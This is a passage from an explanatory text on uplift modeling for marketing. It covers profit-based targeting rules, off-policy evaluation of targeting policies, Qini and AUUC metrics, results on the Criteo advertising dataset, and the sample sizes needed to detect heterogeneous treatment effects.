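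Spillover between people, such as a forwarded offer, can distort even a randomized experiment. Customer 1's outcome then depends on who else got a letter, so Y(1) is no longer well defined. Experimenters can reduce the problem by randomizing larger units. The Michigan mailing and Miami canvassing experiments both randomized whole households, so people who lived together were in the same arm. Stith and colleagues list a related requirement, that the treatment be the same for everyone who receives it. If half the "calls" in a bank's records came from a branch manager and half from a recorded voice, the model estimates the uplift of that mixture, and the estimate will be wrong for the next campaign if the mixture changes.

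## Turning estimates into decisions and scoring them on recorded experiments

An uplift estimate becomes a decision once the company sets it against the cost of the treatment. Let m be the margin on a purchase and c the cost of a letter. A customer with characteristics x is worth m × μ₁(x) − c on average if the shop mails her, and m × μ₀(x) if it doesn't. The expected gain from mailing is the difference,

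m × τ(x) − c,

so the shop should mail her if her uplift τ(x) exceeds c/m.

### The profit rule

In the shop example with three groups of 1,000 customers, suppose a purchase brings in $30 and a letter costs $0.50. The break-even uplift is then 0.50/30, or 1.67 percentage points, and only group B's uplift is higher.

| Whom the shop mails | Uplift | Extra margin | Postage | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
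| Group A | +1 point | $300 | $500 | −$200 |
| Group B | +4 points | $1,200 | $500 | +$700 |
| Group C | −2 points | −$600 | $500 | −$1,100 |
| Everyone | +1 point | $900 | $1,500 | −$600 |

Sending 1,000 letters to group A produces only ten extra purchases, so the shop spends $50 on postage for each extra purchase and earns a $30 margin on it. Mailing everyone raises sales but loses $600. A shop that knew only the average effect of one percentage point would be right to cancel the mass mailing, but it would miss the $700 it could earn by mailing group B.

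With a fixed budget, the shop also has to decide whom to mail first. If it can afford 600 letters, it should send them all to group B and earn $420. If it can afford 2,000, it should still mail only group B. When margins or costs differ between customers, ranking by uplift alone gives the wrong order, and the company should rank people by expected extra margin per dollar spent. A $5 phone call that adds 10 points to the chance of a $200 sale returns $4 per dollar, while a letter to group B returns $2.40. The company should make the calls first, then work down the list until the money runs out or the return falls below a dollar for each dollar spent.

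Coupons complicate the rule because the company pays for them only when someone buys. Haupt and Lessmann (2020), in *Targeting Customers Under Response-Dependent Costs*, analyze this case. If every mailed buyer uses a discount of d dollars, the expected gain becomes

m × τ(x) − d × μ₁(x) − c.

A $5 coupon sent by email has no postage, so the company pays only when a customer uses it. Group B, which buys at 6% with the offer and 2% without, yields 30 × 0.04 − 5 × 0.06 = $0.90 per customer. Another group that buys at 24% with the offer and 20% without has the same uplift but yields 30 × 0.04 − 5 × 0.24 = $0, because the discounts cancel the gain from extra sales. The company therefore needs to estimate both the uplift and the probability of buying with the offer, so a model of purchases is still useful. On data from an online shop's coupon campaign, Haupt and Lessmann found that accounting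 for the cost of the coupon raised profit substantially, even when they assumed the same average effect for every customer.

All these rules assume that the shop knows τ(x), but it has only an estimate. A model that is one point too high for everybody ranks the groups correctly but puts A at 2 points, above break-even, and the shop loses $200 on that group. *UpliftBench* (Li, 2026) includes a proposition that adding a constant to every prediction leaves any rank-based measure unchanged but can change whom a threshold rule treats. A good ranking is therefore enough for a company with a fixed number of letters, but a company that decides how many to send also needs accurate estimates around the break-even point.

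### Replaying an experiment

Before a company uses a model to choose who gets a letter, it will want to know what the model's decisions would earn. A targeting policy π takes a person's characteristics and returns 1 (treat) or 0 (don't treat). Its value is the average outcome if everyone gets what the policy prescribes. Off-policy evaluation estimates this value from an experiment that assigned treatment at random instead of by the policy.

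For some people, the coin happened to do what the policy would have done. The analyst keeps those people, weights each by one over the probability of the assignment they got, and averages over everyone in the experiment:

V(π) = (1/n) × the sum over all n people of [W = π(x)] × Y / P(W | x).

The square bracket is 1 if the person's assignment matches the policy and 0 if it doesn't. P(W | x) is e(x) for a treated person and 1 − e(x) for a control.

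Here are eight customers from a fair-coin experiment, scored against the policy "mail new customers only".

| Customer | Type | Got a letter | Spent | Matches the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New | Yes | $40 | Yes |
| 2 | New | No | $0 | No |
| 3 | New | Yes | $0 | Yes |
| 4 | New | No | $0 | No |
| 5 | Old | Yes | $50 | No |
| 6 | Old | No | $60 | Yes |
| 7 | Old | No | $0 | Yes |
| 8 | Old | Yes | $20 | No |

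The four matching customers spent $100. Each had a probability of one half of landing where they did, so each counts twice, and the estimate is $200/8 = $25 per customer. The method works because the new customers who got letters are a random half of all new customers, and can stand in for the half who got none. The same goes for old customers without letters. (To account for postage, the analyst subtracts $0.50 from the outcome of each mailed customer.)

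We can use the same eight records to score other policies. Mailing everyone comes out at $27.50, mailing nobody at $15, and mailing only old customers at $17.50. These figures are almost pure noise with so few people, but the method is the same at any sample size. The coin flips did not depend on any policy, so whatever the policy, some people got the treatment it would have chosen for them. One randomized dataset can therefore be used to score any number of policies, including those invented years later.

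Companies often run "champion versus challenger" tests, which randomly assign customers to the current policy or a new one and compare the totals. Such a test compares only those two policies. Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2020), in *Efficiently Evaluating Targeting Policies*, recommend randomizing the letters instead, so that the company can compare any two policies afterwards. The company can also make the comparison more precise by leaving out customers whom both policies treat alike, since the choice of policy makes no difference to them. For example, "mail B" and "mail A and B" differ only in how they treat group A, so purchases in the other two groups add only noise.

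The weighting wastes information, because it drops everyone who doesn't match. Like the transformed outcome, it is also at the mercy of the coin. If eight customers each spend $30 whatever happens and five of them match the policy, the estimate is 5 × 2 × $30/8 = $37.50. The doubly robust version, built like the DR-learner's label, starts from a model's prediction for everyone and uses the matching people only to correct it:

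V(π) = the average over all n people of μ_π(x) + [W = π(x)] × (Y − μ_W(x)) / P(W | x).

Here μ_π(x) is the predicted outcome under the treatment the policy prescribes. A model that predicts $30 for these customers makes no errors, so there is nothing to correct and the estimate is $30, however the coin fell. As with the DR-learner, a bad model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the company knows the assignment probabilities. *Policy Learning I*, a chapter of an online textbook, simulates an experiment with 1,000 people. The doubly robust standard error was about 10% lower than that of a simple comparison of group averages (0.0086 against 0.0095), which is about the same improvement as adding 20% more people.

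A policy, like the leaves of an honest tree, should be scored on people whose data were not used to produce it. Even on fresh data, the score will be too high if the analyst tries many policies and reports only the best. If 20 policies are all worthless and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of $100, the best will appear to earn about $190 on average. To avoid this bias, the analyst can choose the best policy on one part of the records and estimate its value on another.

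### Uplift curves and the Qini coefficient

A company that hasn't settled its budget may want to score the whole ranking instead of one policy. It sorts the people in a test set from the highest predicted uplift to the lowest, and at each depth k takes the k people at the top. Liu and Yuan (2025), in *We Have It Covered*, define the gain at that depth as

f(k) = (average outcome of the treated in the top k − average outcome of the controls in the top k) × k.

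The *uplift curve* plots f(k) against k. The *Qini curve* multiplies the same difference by the number of treated people in the top k instead of by k. In a randomized experiment, the treated share of the top k is nearly the same for every k, so the two curves have nearly the same shape.

For the shop, with true uplifts and no noise, the curves pass through these points.

| Letters sent | Extra purchases, uplift ranking (B, A, C) | Extra purchases, response ranking (A, C, B) | Extra purchases, random order |
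|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 50 | −10 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

All the curves end at 30, the gain from mailing everybody. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026), which applies uplift models to a nationwide home blood pressure monitoring program, explains how to read a curve before its endpoint. A rising stretch indicates people whom the treatment helps, a flat stretch indicates people whose outcome doesn't depend on it, and a falling stretch is consistent with sleeping dogs. A flat stretch could also contain persuadables and sleeping dogs in equal numbers, since the curve shows only averages.

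The *area under the uplift curve* (AUUC) summarizes the curve as a single number. With the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1, the AUUC is 35 extra purchases for the uplift ranking, 15 for the random order and 5 for the response ranking. The *Qini coefficient* is the area between a model's curve and the random line, so it is 20 for the uplift ranking and −10 for the response ranking. Papers and software packages differ in how they scale these areas, handle ties and draw the baseline, so a Qini of 0.4 in one study and 40 in another may describe equally good models.

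The *targeting operator characteristic* (TOC) at depth u is the uplift among the top-ranked fraction u of people minus the uplift of everyone. For the shop's uplift ranking, it is 3 points at one third, 1.5 at two thirds and 0 at the end. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* that the area under the TOC curve (AUTOC) and the Qini coefficient are two weightings of the same quantity. AUTOC weights every depth equally, while Qini multiplies the TOC by u and so gives less weight to the top of the list, where a small group with a large effect would show up. In their simulations with 400 people, AUTOC tended to be better at detecting differences when only a tenth of the population responded to the treatment, and Qini was better when responses varied across most of the population.

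### Why accuracy is a poor guide to profit

People usually judge machine-learning models by how well they predict outcomes, but this is a poor measure of how well they predict uplift. A model that ignores the shop's letter might predict purchase rates of 19.5% for group A, 4% for B and 9% for C, halfway between each group's rates with and without a letter. In an experiment with equal arms, its mean squared error is 0.0924, while a perfect model that knows all six purchase rates has an error of 0.0923. Almost all the error comes from the unpredictability of individual purchases, so knowing the letter's exact effect on each group reduces the error by less than 0.2%. Yet the shop can't tell from the model that ignores the letter that it should write to group B.

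Accuracy in predicting uplift is a better measure, but it still isn't the same as profit. If a model estimates group B's uplift at 10 points when it is 4, the large error loses no money, because the shop mails B either way. A smaller error, estimating group A's uplift at 2 points when it is 1, loses the shop $200 because it leads the shop to mail a group it should skip.

*Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) measures how much this matters for choosing a method. Academic papers usually test estimators on semi-simulated data, which combine real people's characteristics with invented outcomes so that the true uplift is known. They score the estimators by the root mean squared error of the predicted uplift. Companies can't compute that error, so they rely on measures such as Qini. Among 19 methods tested on the same semi-simulated data, the one with the smallest uplift error ranked on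 average 12th by Qini and 13th by the uplift among the top 20% of people. The measures that companies use also agreed only loosely with each other. Their average rank correlation was 0.36 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation), compared with 0.26 between them and the academic measures.

Li found a related problem with the Qini coefficient when the outcome is an amount instead of a yes or no. On 100 semi-simulated datasets based on an infant health program, Qini's ranking of six methods had almost no correlation with their true accuracy (0.07), compared with 0.56 for AUUC. Qini did about as well as AUUC on two other families of datasets, and Li tested several explanations for the failure without finding the cause. A company that models revenue can at least compute both metrics and be wary of a method that ranks first on only one.

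The threshold problem also appeared in data from a job-training experiment. Li chose among 12 methods using Qini, AUUC or the uplift at the top of the list, then treated everyone with a positive predicted effect. The chosen methods did no better than ones picked at random. Choosing by off-policy value did better. So did keeping the method chosen by Qini but resetting the threshold on separate folds, which removed 81% of the shortfall. When a fixed budget replaced the threshold, the ranking measures worked as well as off-policy value. The effect sizes are rough because the ten datasets were re-splits of one sample, but the results fit the proposition about adding a constant.

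### The Criteo data

Companies keep most large advertising experiments private, as *A Large Scale Benchmark for Individual Treatment Effect Prediction and Uplift Modeling* (2021) notes, so researchers repeatedly use one public dataset from Criteo, an online advertising company. Criteo pooled several tests that withheld advertising from a random part of the population. According to Criteo AI Lab's *Criteo Uplift Prediction Dataset* (2018), the corrected version has 13,979,592 rows, one per user, and 85% of the users are in the treated group. Each row has 12 anonymous features and records whether the user visited the advertiser's site and whether they converted (became a customer).

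The effects are small in absolute terms. Yadlowsky and colleagues report visit rates of 4.85% for treated users and 3.82% for controls, and conversion rates of 0.31% and 0.19%. At the shop's $30 margin, the 0.12-point uplift in conversions is worth 3.6 cents per person, enough to cover the cost of a banner but not a letter. The effects also vary widely. *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026) split a tenth of the users at the median of each feature and compared the average effect on conversions in the two halves. For feature f8, one half's effect was 65 times the other's, mostly because the weaker effect was close to zero.

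Criteo removed records unevenly from its dataset to hide the true size of its advertising effects, so results on it can't be converted into money. The first version, with 25,309,483 rows, also had a leak. Advertising worked better for some advertisers than for others, and users' features differed by advertiser, so a model could score well by identifying which advertiser a user belonged to. Yadlowsky and colleagues report that the correction lowered the average relative increase in visits from 68.7% to 27.0% and raised the increase in conversions from 37.2% to 59.4%. The old file is still in circulation. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) describes its Criteo data with the row count and the visit and conversion rates of the first version.

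*A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (Singh, 2026), one of the two largest tests on the corrected data, trained S-, T- and X-learners on 80% of the records and scored them on the rest. The S-learner had the highest Qini coefficient at 0.376, followed by the X-learner at 0.362 and the T-learner at 0.350. The 20% of users it ranked highest accounted for 77.7% of all the extra visits, about 3.9 times what a random 20% would give. (Singh's text calls them conversions, but the models predicted visits.) Since the average uplift was about one percentage point, the uplift was roughly 4 points in the top fifth and 0.3 points among everyone else. An advertiser paying a fixed amount per contact could drop 80% of the contacts and keep more than three quarters of the extra visits.

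Random targeting is easy to beat, though, and Singh did not compare against a response model. Yadlowsky and colleagues had earlier done so on 320,000 training records and 320,000 test records, ranking users once by a causal forest's uplift estimates and once by a plain forecast of who would visit or convert without advertising. By Qini, the two rankings were indistinguishable for both outcomes (0.0058 and 0.0059 for visits). By AUTOC, the causal forest was 25% better for visits, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, and no better for conversions. Its advantage was confined to the top 10% of users, so an advertiser who meant to contact a fifth of the users might have done nearly as well with an ordinary response model. In this data, the people most inclined to visit were mostly also those whom the advertising influenced most.

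Singh's models also predicted too little uplift. Their predictions averaged 0.70 to 0.74 points, while the two arms of the full dataset differ by 1.03 points. A slight imbalance between the arms or a bias in the models could explain the gap. Either way, the models may still rank people well, but an advertiser who compared their estimates with a break-even point would treat too few people.

Singh used a causal forest, trained on a much smaller sample, to put a 95% confidence interval around each user's uplift. The whole interval lay above zero for 1.9% of users, whom Singh calls confident persuadables, and below zero for 0.1%, the confident sleeping dogs. The remaining 98% were uncertain. If advertising had no effect on anybody, correct 95% intervals would still lie entirely above zero for about 2.5% of users and entirely below zero for another 2.5%. The 1.9% therefore can't show that persuadable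 users exist, and the 0.1% gives no sign of sleeping dogs. The steep Qini curve is much better evidence of persuadable users.

Even someone whose uplift is certain to be positive may not be a persuadable, meaning a person who visits only because of the advertising. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) sorted Criteo users into 20 equal bins by predicted uplift and estimated the share of persuadables in each. In the top bin, the share was between 5.42% and 36.62%, with 90% confidence. Most users in that bin would therefore have done the same thing with or without the advertising.

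### Which method wins

Four comparisons on the Criteo data have four different outcomes.

| Study | Records | Outcome | Methods compared | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yadlowsky and colleagues | 640,000 | Visits, conversions | Causal forest, response model | Tie by Qini; causal forest by AUTOC for visits |
| Singh | 13.98 million | Visits | S-, T- and X-learner, causal forest | S-learner |
| Panagopoulos | 13.98 million | Conversions | S-, T- and X-learner, each with two base models | X-learner |
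| Li | 100,000 | Visits | Nine, including all of Singh's | Class transformation, then causal forest |

Class transformation, which performed best in Li's test, is related to the transformed outcome method and suits yes-or-no results. The causal forest came last in Singh's test but beat every meta-learner in Li's, where all methods had the same amount of data. Singh suggests the forest scored poorly because it was trained on about 280,000 records, while the other methods were trained on 11.2 million.

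Li also shows how unstable such rankings are. With 10,000 records instead of 100,000, the ranking of the six meta-learners and forests was unrelated to the ranking at the larger size (a correlation of −0.03). The X-learner moved from last place to second, and the R-learner from third place to last. At 10,000 records, each test portion contained only about 19 control-group users who had visited, so a few chance visits could change the ranking. Even at 100,000, class transformation's lead over the causal forest was within the noise. Singh's gap between the S-learner and the X-learner, 0.376 against 0.362, comes from a single split of the data and has no error bars, so it's hard to say whether it would hold on a second split.

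Li ran the same 12 methods on four other public marketing datasets. The best method clearly outperformed the rest on only one, from the retailer Lenta. On a sample of 10,000 customers from another retailer, X5, no method's Qini coefficient was materially above zero, so that test did not show that targeting by predicted uplift was better than choosing customers at random.

The broadest comparison, by Panagopoulos, used 117 datasets, of which 112 were semi-simulated and five real. The best method depended on both the dataset and the measure. For one email campaign, the T-learner scored highest on uplift in the top 20%, the S-learner on Qini and the DR-learner on AUTOC. Rankings from semi-simulated data, where X- and T-learners did best, did not carry over to real data, where the S-learner did best. Overall, S-, T- and X-learners built on boosted trees took the top three places, ahead of neural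 networks designed for causal estimation. This fits the impression from the Criteo results that a strong prediction method matters more than the choice of meta-learner.

*Benchmarking for Deep Uplift Modeling in Online Marketing* (2024) notes that every study of neural uplift models reports beating the state of the art, but that they prepare data and score models so differently that even results for the same model aren't comparable.

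A fair comparison of models needs a measure of uncertainty for the whole curve. Companies usually mail only the people their current model ranks highest, so they have no outcomes for drawing the rest of the curve or judging another model that prefers other people. Liu and Yuan, who work at the lending company Upstart, propose adding a small random sample of everybody to the mailing. The analyst then weights each person by one over their probability of selection, redraws the curves on many random resamples of the records, and uses the middle 95% as a confidence band. The random sample costs some profit, but it lets the company score several models from one campaign.

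### What old records leave out

Off-policy evaluation can only score policies that choose among treatments the experiment tried. With data from an experiment on one letter, it can score any rule for sending that letter, but not a rule for sending a second design or a $5 coupon. It also can't score a policy that would treat customers who had no chance of getting the treatment, because the policy's choice for them never matches what they received.

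The records also cover only a single round. Criteo counted visits and conversions over two weeks, so the data can't show whether the advertising created customers or only made them buy sooner. A policy that targets the same responsive people every month may make them less responsive, which their reaction to the first letter won't reveal. A replay also can't show what happens when competitors respond, or when people hear about an offer that others got. It estimates how the policy would have done on that occasion with those customers, and the company has to assume that the next campaign will be similar.

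Splitting one dataset at random into training and test parts doesn't check that assumption, since both parts share the same campaign, season and customers. A harder test trains on one experiment and scores on another. Yadlowsky and colleagues did this with two trials of intensive blood pressure treatment, with 9,069 and 4,535 patients. They tested five ways of ranking patients, including two uplift models and two standard heart-risk scores. They fitted the models on one trial and scored them on the other, in both directions. No ranking picked out patients who benefited detectably more than average in either trial. The trials may have been too small to show a difference, or the benefit may have been similar for everyone. Earlier papers had reported significant differences in benefit between patients in the same two trials. After corresponding with the earlier researchers, Yadlowsky and colleagues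 concluded that subtle problems of method or reporting tended to invalidate some of those findings.

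## How much targeting can gain in theory

A company that doesn't target picks the option that works best on average and uses it for everyone. Targeting beats that policy only if some people would do better with a different option, such as another letter or no letter. If the same option is best for everyone, targeting gains nothing, even if that option helps some people more than others.

Stanford computer scientist Emma Brunskill uses job training as an example in the university's *Statistical test helps judge the value of personalization* (2026). If a program raises young people's wages a lot and older people's a little, everyone should still get it. If it lowers young people's wages by keeping them out of the labor market, leaving them out may be beneficial.

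The same holds for the shop with three groups of customers. Mailing everyone brings 30 extra purchases and leaving out group C brings 50, because the letter puts off some customers in group C. If the letter had raised group C's purchase rate by a point, the groups would still have had different uplifts, but mailing everyone would have produced the most purchases. Costs can also change which option is best, as postage did for group A, whose extra purchases didn't pay for the letters.

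Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, compare two invented experiments. Customers receive either message A ("sale ends today") or message B, which warns that stock is running low, and each customer has an income score x that averages 5. In the first experiment, B brings in 12 − 2x more than A, so A is better for customers with x above 6. Sending B to everyone yields 26.5 per customer, and sending A to those above 6 raises this to 26.9. In the second experiment, B's advantage is 22 − 2x. This advantage varies between customers exactly as much as before, but A is now better only for customers with x above 11, and almost nobody scores that high. Sending B to everyone and targeting by score both yield 31.5.

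### The three quantities

Shchetkina and Berman show that the gain depends on how much people's responses to the same treatment vary (the standard deviation s), the correlation r between a person's responses to different treatments, and the gap d between the treatments' average results. The correlation is high if the people who buy a lot after message A also buy a lot after message B.

In the simplest case, two treatments are equally good on average, responses to each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the company knows exactly how everyone would respond to both. The better of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them, so targeting gains half the average distance between a person's two responses. The difference between the responses is also normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation s√(2(1 − r)). The average distance from zero is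 0.798 times that standard deviation, and half of it is

gain = 0.564 × s × √(1 − r).

If purchase rates vary between customers with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the gain is 0.36 points at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.80 points at 0.5. At a correlation of 1, the gain is zero however much customers differ, because nobody responds better to one treatment than to the other.

If one treatment is better on average, targeting has to beat that treatment. Writing v for s√(2(1 − r)), the gain becomes

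v × φ(d/v) − d × Φ(−d/v),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve to the left of it. With s still at 2 points, the gains are as follows.

| Gap between the two averages | Gain at r = 0.5 | Gain at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 points | 0.36 points |
| 1 point | 0.40 points | 0.06 points |
| 2 points | 0.17 points | 0.004 points |

When one treatment is a point better than the other on average, the gain from targeting falls by half if the two treatments are fairly different and by five sixths if they are similar. A company that has found a clear winner among similar messages may therefore do nearly as well by sending that message to everyone as by targeting.

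Adding treatments usually increases the gain from targeting, since there are more options for each person. Shchetkina and Berman found an exception in simulations where most treatments were equally good and a few were much better or worse. With more treatments, the experiment was more likely to include an outstanding one, and targeting then improved little on giving that treatment to everyone. The company still benefits from finding the outstanding treatment, but it has less to gain from targeting.

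All these figures are upper limits, because a real company can act only on differences that show up in its data, and it has to estimate those from a limited experiment.

### Two flu-vaccination experiments

Shchetkina and Berman then analyzed two experiments by Katherine Milkman and colleagues on text messages that encouraged people to get a flu shot. In the Walmart study, 689,693 people received one of 22 reminders or no message. In the Penn-Geisinger study, 74,811 patients with upcoming appointments at two health systems in the northeastern United States received one of 19 messages or none. On average the messages raised vaccination rates by 2.0 percentage points in the first study and 1.8 in the second.

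Shchetkina and Berman trained five targeting methods on 70% of each dataset and used off-policy evaluation to score them on the rest. They compared each method with sending everyone the message that performed best in the training data. A causal forest scored highest in both studies. The table gives vaccination rates in the test data, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Study | Best single message | Causal forest | Relative gain | Relative gain of the other four methods |
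|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 31.2% (0.5) | 32.4% (0.6) | 4% | 0% to 3% |
| Penn-Geisinger | 31.5% (1.4) | 37.3% (1.8) | 18% | 3% to 11% |

The 18% gain is uncertain. Each score comes only from test patients who happened to receive the message that the policy would have chosen, about 1,100 people in the Penn-Geisinger study if the arms were equal in size. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gain of 5.8 points has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the true gain could be as small as 1 point or as large as 10. The Walmart gain of 1.2 points has a standard error of about 0.8 and could be zero. Reporting the best of five methods on the same test data also tends to overstate the gain. *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Targeting?*, an August 2024 draft by the same authors, puts the two gains at 3% and 13%.

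In the model, the difference between the studies comes mainly from s, which was 26.7 points in the Penn-Geisinger study and 7.8 in the Walmart study. The correlation between messages was less favorable to targeting in the Penn-Geisinger study (0.80, against 0.61 in the Walmart study), and the messages' average results varied equally little in both. When Shchetkina and Berman put the Penn-Geisinger value of s into the Walmart model, the predicted gain rose from 0.4 to 10.1 points.

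Much of the difference in s came from what the researchers knew about people. The Penn-Geisinger data had 22 facts about each patient, including past flu shots, and the Walmart data had 12. When Shchetkina and Berman used only the facts in both datasets, the Penn-Geisinger s fell from 26.7 to 8.9 points.

The estimated correlation seems too low, though. With s at 26.7 points and r at 0.80, the difference between a patient's chances of vaccination under two messages would have a standard deviation of about 17 points, although the average message changed the vaccination rate by only 1.8 points. Much of the variation between patients must reflect who gets a flu shot every year whatever the text says, and that part is the same under every message. Shchetkina and Berman explain that prediction errors make messages look less alike than they are. They designed their estimator to reduce this problem,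 but with only about 2,600 training patients per message, it may not have removed it. This matters because, for two equally good messages, the formula gives a gain of 6.7 points at a correlation of 0.80 but only 1.5 points at 0.99.

### Testing whether targeting pays

A company can also test whether its data support targeting. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, split the records into parts. They use some parts to learn both a targeting policy and the best single treatment, others to fit outcome models, and the remaining part to estimate the difference between the policy and the single treatment with a doubly robust formula. They then rotate the parts, repeat the process over many random splits and combine the results.

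They tried the test on four datasets.

| Setting | People | Options | Estimated gain over the best single option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job training | 10,214 | Program or no program | $10.10 ± 2.77 in weekly wages |
| Chronic depression | 647 | Drug, psychotherapy or both | Not significant |
| Online courses | 199,517 | Five interventions to encourage students to finish | 0.18 ± 0.26 points in completion rate |
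| Joke recommendation | 48,447 | Ten jokes | 0.134 ± 0.021 points in rating, out of 5 |

The job-training result shows only that the test can find a gain, because Li and Brunskill altered the wages of participants aged 18 and 19 to make the program harmful for them. The clearest real success was with the jokes, where the policy could use each person's ratings of 90 other jokes. The policy for online courses had six facts about each student.

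Repeated splitting matters because a single split can mislead. A simpler test that divides the depression data once into halves showed a significant gain in 8% of random splits, although two earlier analyses of the same trial had found no reason to personalize. A negative result from Li and Brunskill's test doesn't prove that targeting is useless, because the test covers only the kind of policy the analyst chose to consider. The proof that the test avoids false positives assumes that one treatment is strictly best on average, so it doesn't cover two treatments that are equally good on average, where the potential gain is largest.

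### How many people an experiment needs

Learning who responds differently takes far more data than learning whether a treatment works. Suppose a letter raises the purchase rate from 2% to 2.5%. An experiment with 80% power, meaning that it would detect this effect four times out of five, needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.025 × 0.975) / 0.005²

people in each arm. The 1.96 keeps the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 provides the power. The answer is about 14,000 per arm, or 28,000 in all.

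Now suppose the effect is 0.625 points in one half of the population and 0.375 in the other, a difference of 0.25 points. In the 28,000-person experiment, the overall effect has a standard error of 0.18 points. Each half contains half as many people, so its effect has a standard error √2 times as large, or 0.25 points. The difference between the two effects combines both errors, so its standard error is 0.36 points, twice that of the overall effect. The difference is also half the size of the overall effect, so detecting it as reliably requires cutting its standard error to a quarter of 0.36, which takes 16 times as many people, or about 440,000.

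Effects on how much customers spend are often harder to measure than effects on whether they buy. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 online advertising experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. The experiments cost $2.8 million in total, and most reached millions of customers, yet the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. They concluded that an informative experiment can easily need more than 10 million person-weeks of observation. According to a World Bank blog post on the working paper, only 10 of the 25 experiments were large enough to detect whether the advertising had any effect, and only 3 could distinguish a return of zero from a return of 50%.

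In their 2013 working paper *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao work through a typical campaign that costs $0.14 per person and has to raise sales by $0.35 per person to return 25%. Sales average $7 per person over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. By the same arithmetic as before, detecting the $0.35 effect with 80% power takes about 1.4 million people. Detecting a difference in effect half that size between two halves of the audience would take about 23 million. Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products.

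A company that wants to target also has to train its policy and show that it works. Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2025), in *A Sample Size Calculation for Training and Certifying Targeting Policies*, calculate the sample needed to do both, either to exceed a set level of performance or to beat a baseline policy in a statistical test on new data. It is hard to predict how fast a targeting model improves with more data, so they assume that customers fall into segments that capture their responsiveness.

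### Why a wrong estimate can give the right decision

It is harder to prove that two groups respond differently than to make money from the difference. Suppose a mailing costs $0.15 and a purchase brings in $30, so the break-even uplift is 0.5 points. In the example with two halves, mailing everyone breaks even, while mailing only the more responsive half earns about $19 for every 1,000 customers on the list. With 28,000 people in the experiment, the company is unlikely to prove that the halves differ. But if it mails whichever half showed the larger effect, it will pick the right one about three times in four.

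*Policy-Aware Sampling* (Chen, Ascarza and Netzer, 2026) cites a 2022 paper by Carlos Fernández-Loría and Foster Provost for the distinction between accurate estimates and good decisions. As with the shop's groups A and B, an error from bias or noise costs money only if it moves the estimate across the break-even line. If old sales records always overstate uplift by 4 points, the shop will estimate 8 points for group B instead of 4 and rightly mail it every time. An unbiased estimate from a small experiment, with a standard error of 2 points, would fall below the break-even point of 1.67 about 12% of the time, and the shop would then skip its best customers.

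The same bias does harm in group A, where the true uplift is 1 point but the records would give an estimate of 5. The shop would always mail this group and lose money, whereas with the small experiment it would make that mistake about 37% of the time. So whether bias does harm depends on its direction and on whether the true uplift is above or below the break-even point. A company with only the biased records can't check either of these.

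### Experimenting on the customers who matter

If only some errors change decisions, a company can concentrate its experiment on the customers for whom errors are likely to be expensive. Chen and colleagues score each customer by *expected profit loss*, which is the profit the company would lose by making the wrong decision, averaged over the values that the true effect could plausibly have. If z is the distance between the estimated effect and the cost of treatment, divided by the estimate's standard error, the expected loss is

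standard error × (φ(z) − z × Φ(−z)).

This is the earlier formula for the gain from targeting with two treatments, with the standard error replacing v and the distance from the cost replacing d. For a coupon that costs $2, it gives these values.

| Estimated extra spending | Standard error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| $2.50 | $0.50 | $0.04 |
| $5.00 | $0.50 | Almost zero |
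| $5.00 | $3.00 | $0.25 |

When all the estimates are equally precise, the customers whose estimates are closest to the break-even line of $2 are the most useful to study, because their true effects may lie on either side of it. Studying a customer whose *true* effect is exactly $2 would gain nothing, since the company earns the same with or without the coupon, but the company can't identify such customers from estimates alone. If precision varies, the most useful customers may be far from the line. For example, the last customer in the table is probably worth a coupon, but her estimate is so imprecise that the company could be badly wrong about her.

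The procedure starts with an experiment on a few hundred randomly chosen customers. The company trains a causal forest on the results, calculates the expected loss for each remaining customer, and adds those with the highest expected loss to the experiment. It still decides by coin toss who gets the coupon. The company then retrains the forest and repeats these steps with the next batch. Because the final sample overrepresents some kinds of customers, the company has to reweight it to estimate the average effect.

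Chen and colleagues report that this raised profit by 5% to 10% compared with other ways of choosing the sample, and matched their results with up to 97% fewer people. They obtained these figures by resampling two completed experiments, so no company had yet run its experiment this way. In one of them, a telephone company trying to win back 374,051 dormant customers made an offer to 290,270 of them and kept the rest as controls. The offer lowered average spending by 5.8%, and the customers with the largest effects were also the hardest to predict. Policies trained on the chosen customers earned more than policies trained on random samples of the same size in 67% to 73% of the simulated runs. Experimenting on 10,000 chosen customers gave a better policy than experimenting on all of the roughly 300,000 available, which is probably where the 97% comes from. Chen and colleagues explain that in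 very noisy data the extra customers add little information and dilute the useful ones. Simply sampling the customers with the most uncertain estimates worked about as well.

The other experiment was a Starbucks promotion sent to half of 126,184 app users. The data didn't include the terms of the offer, so Chen and colleagues tried two assumptions. If the promotion was a half-price discount, random sampling needed at least 50,000 customers to match what their method achieved with 35,000, or 30% fewer. If the promotion cost nothing, their method did no better than random sampling, because sending the promotion to everyone was already close to the best policy.

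## Field experiments in marketing

Contact from a company can backfire, as the win-back offer to dormant phone customers did. Marketing researchers have studied this problem most closely in retention campaigns, where a poorly chosen treatment can cause customers to leave.

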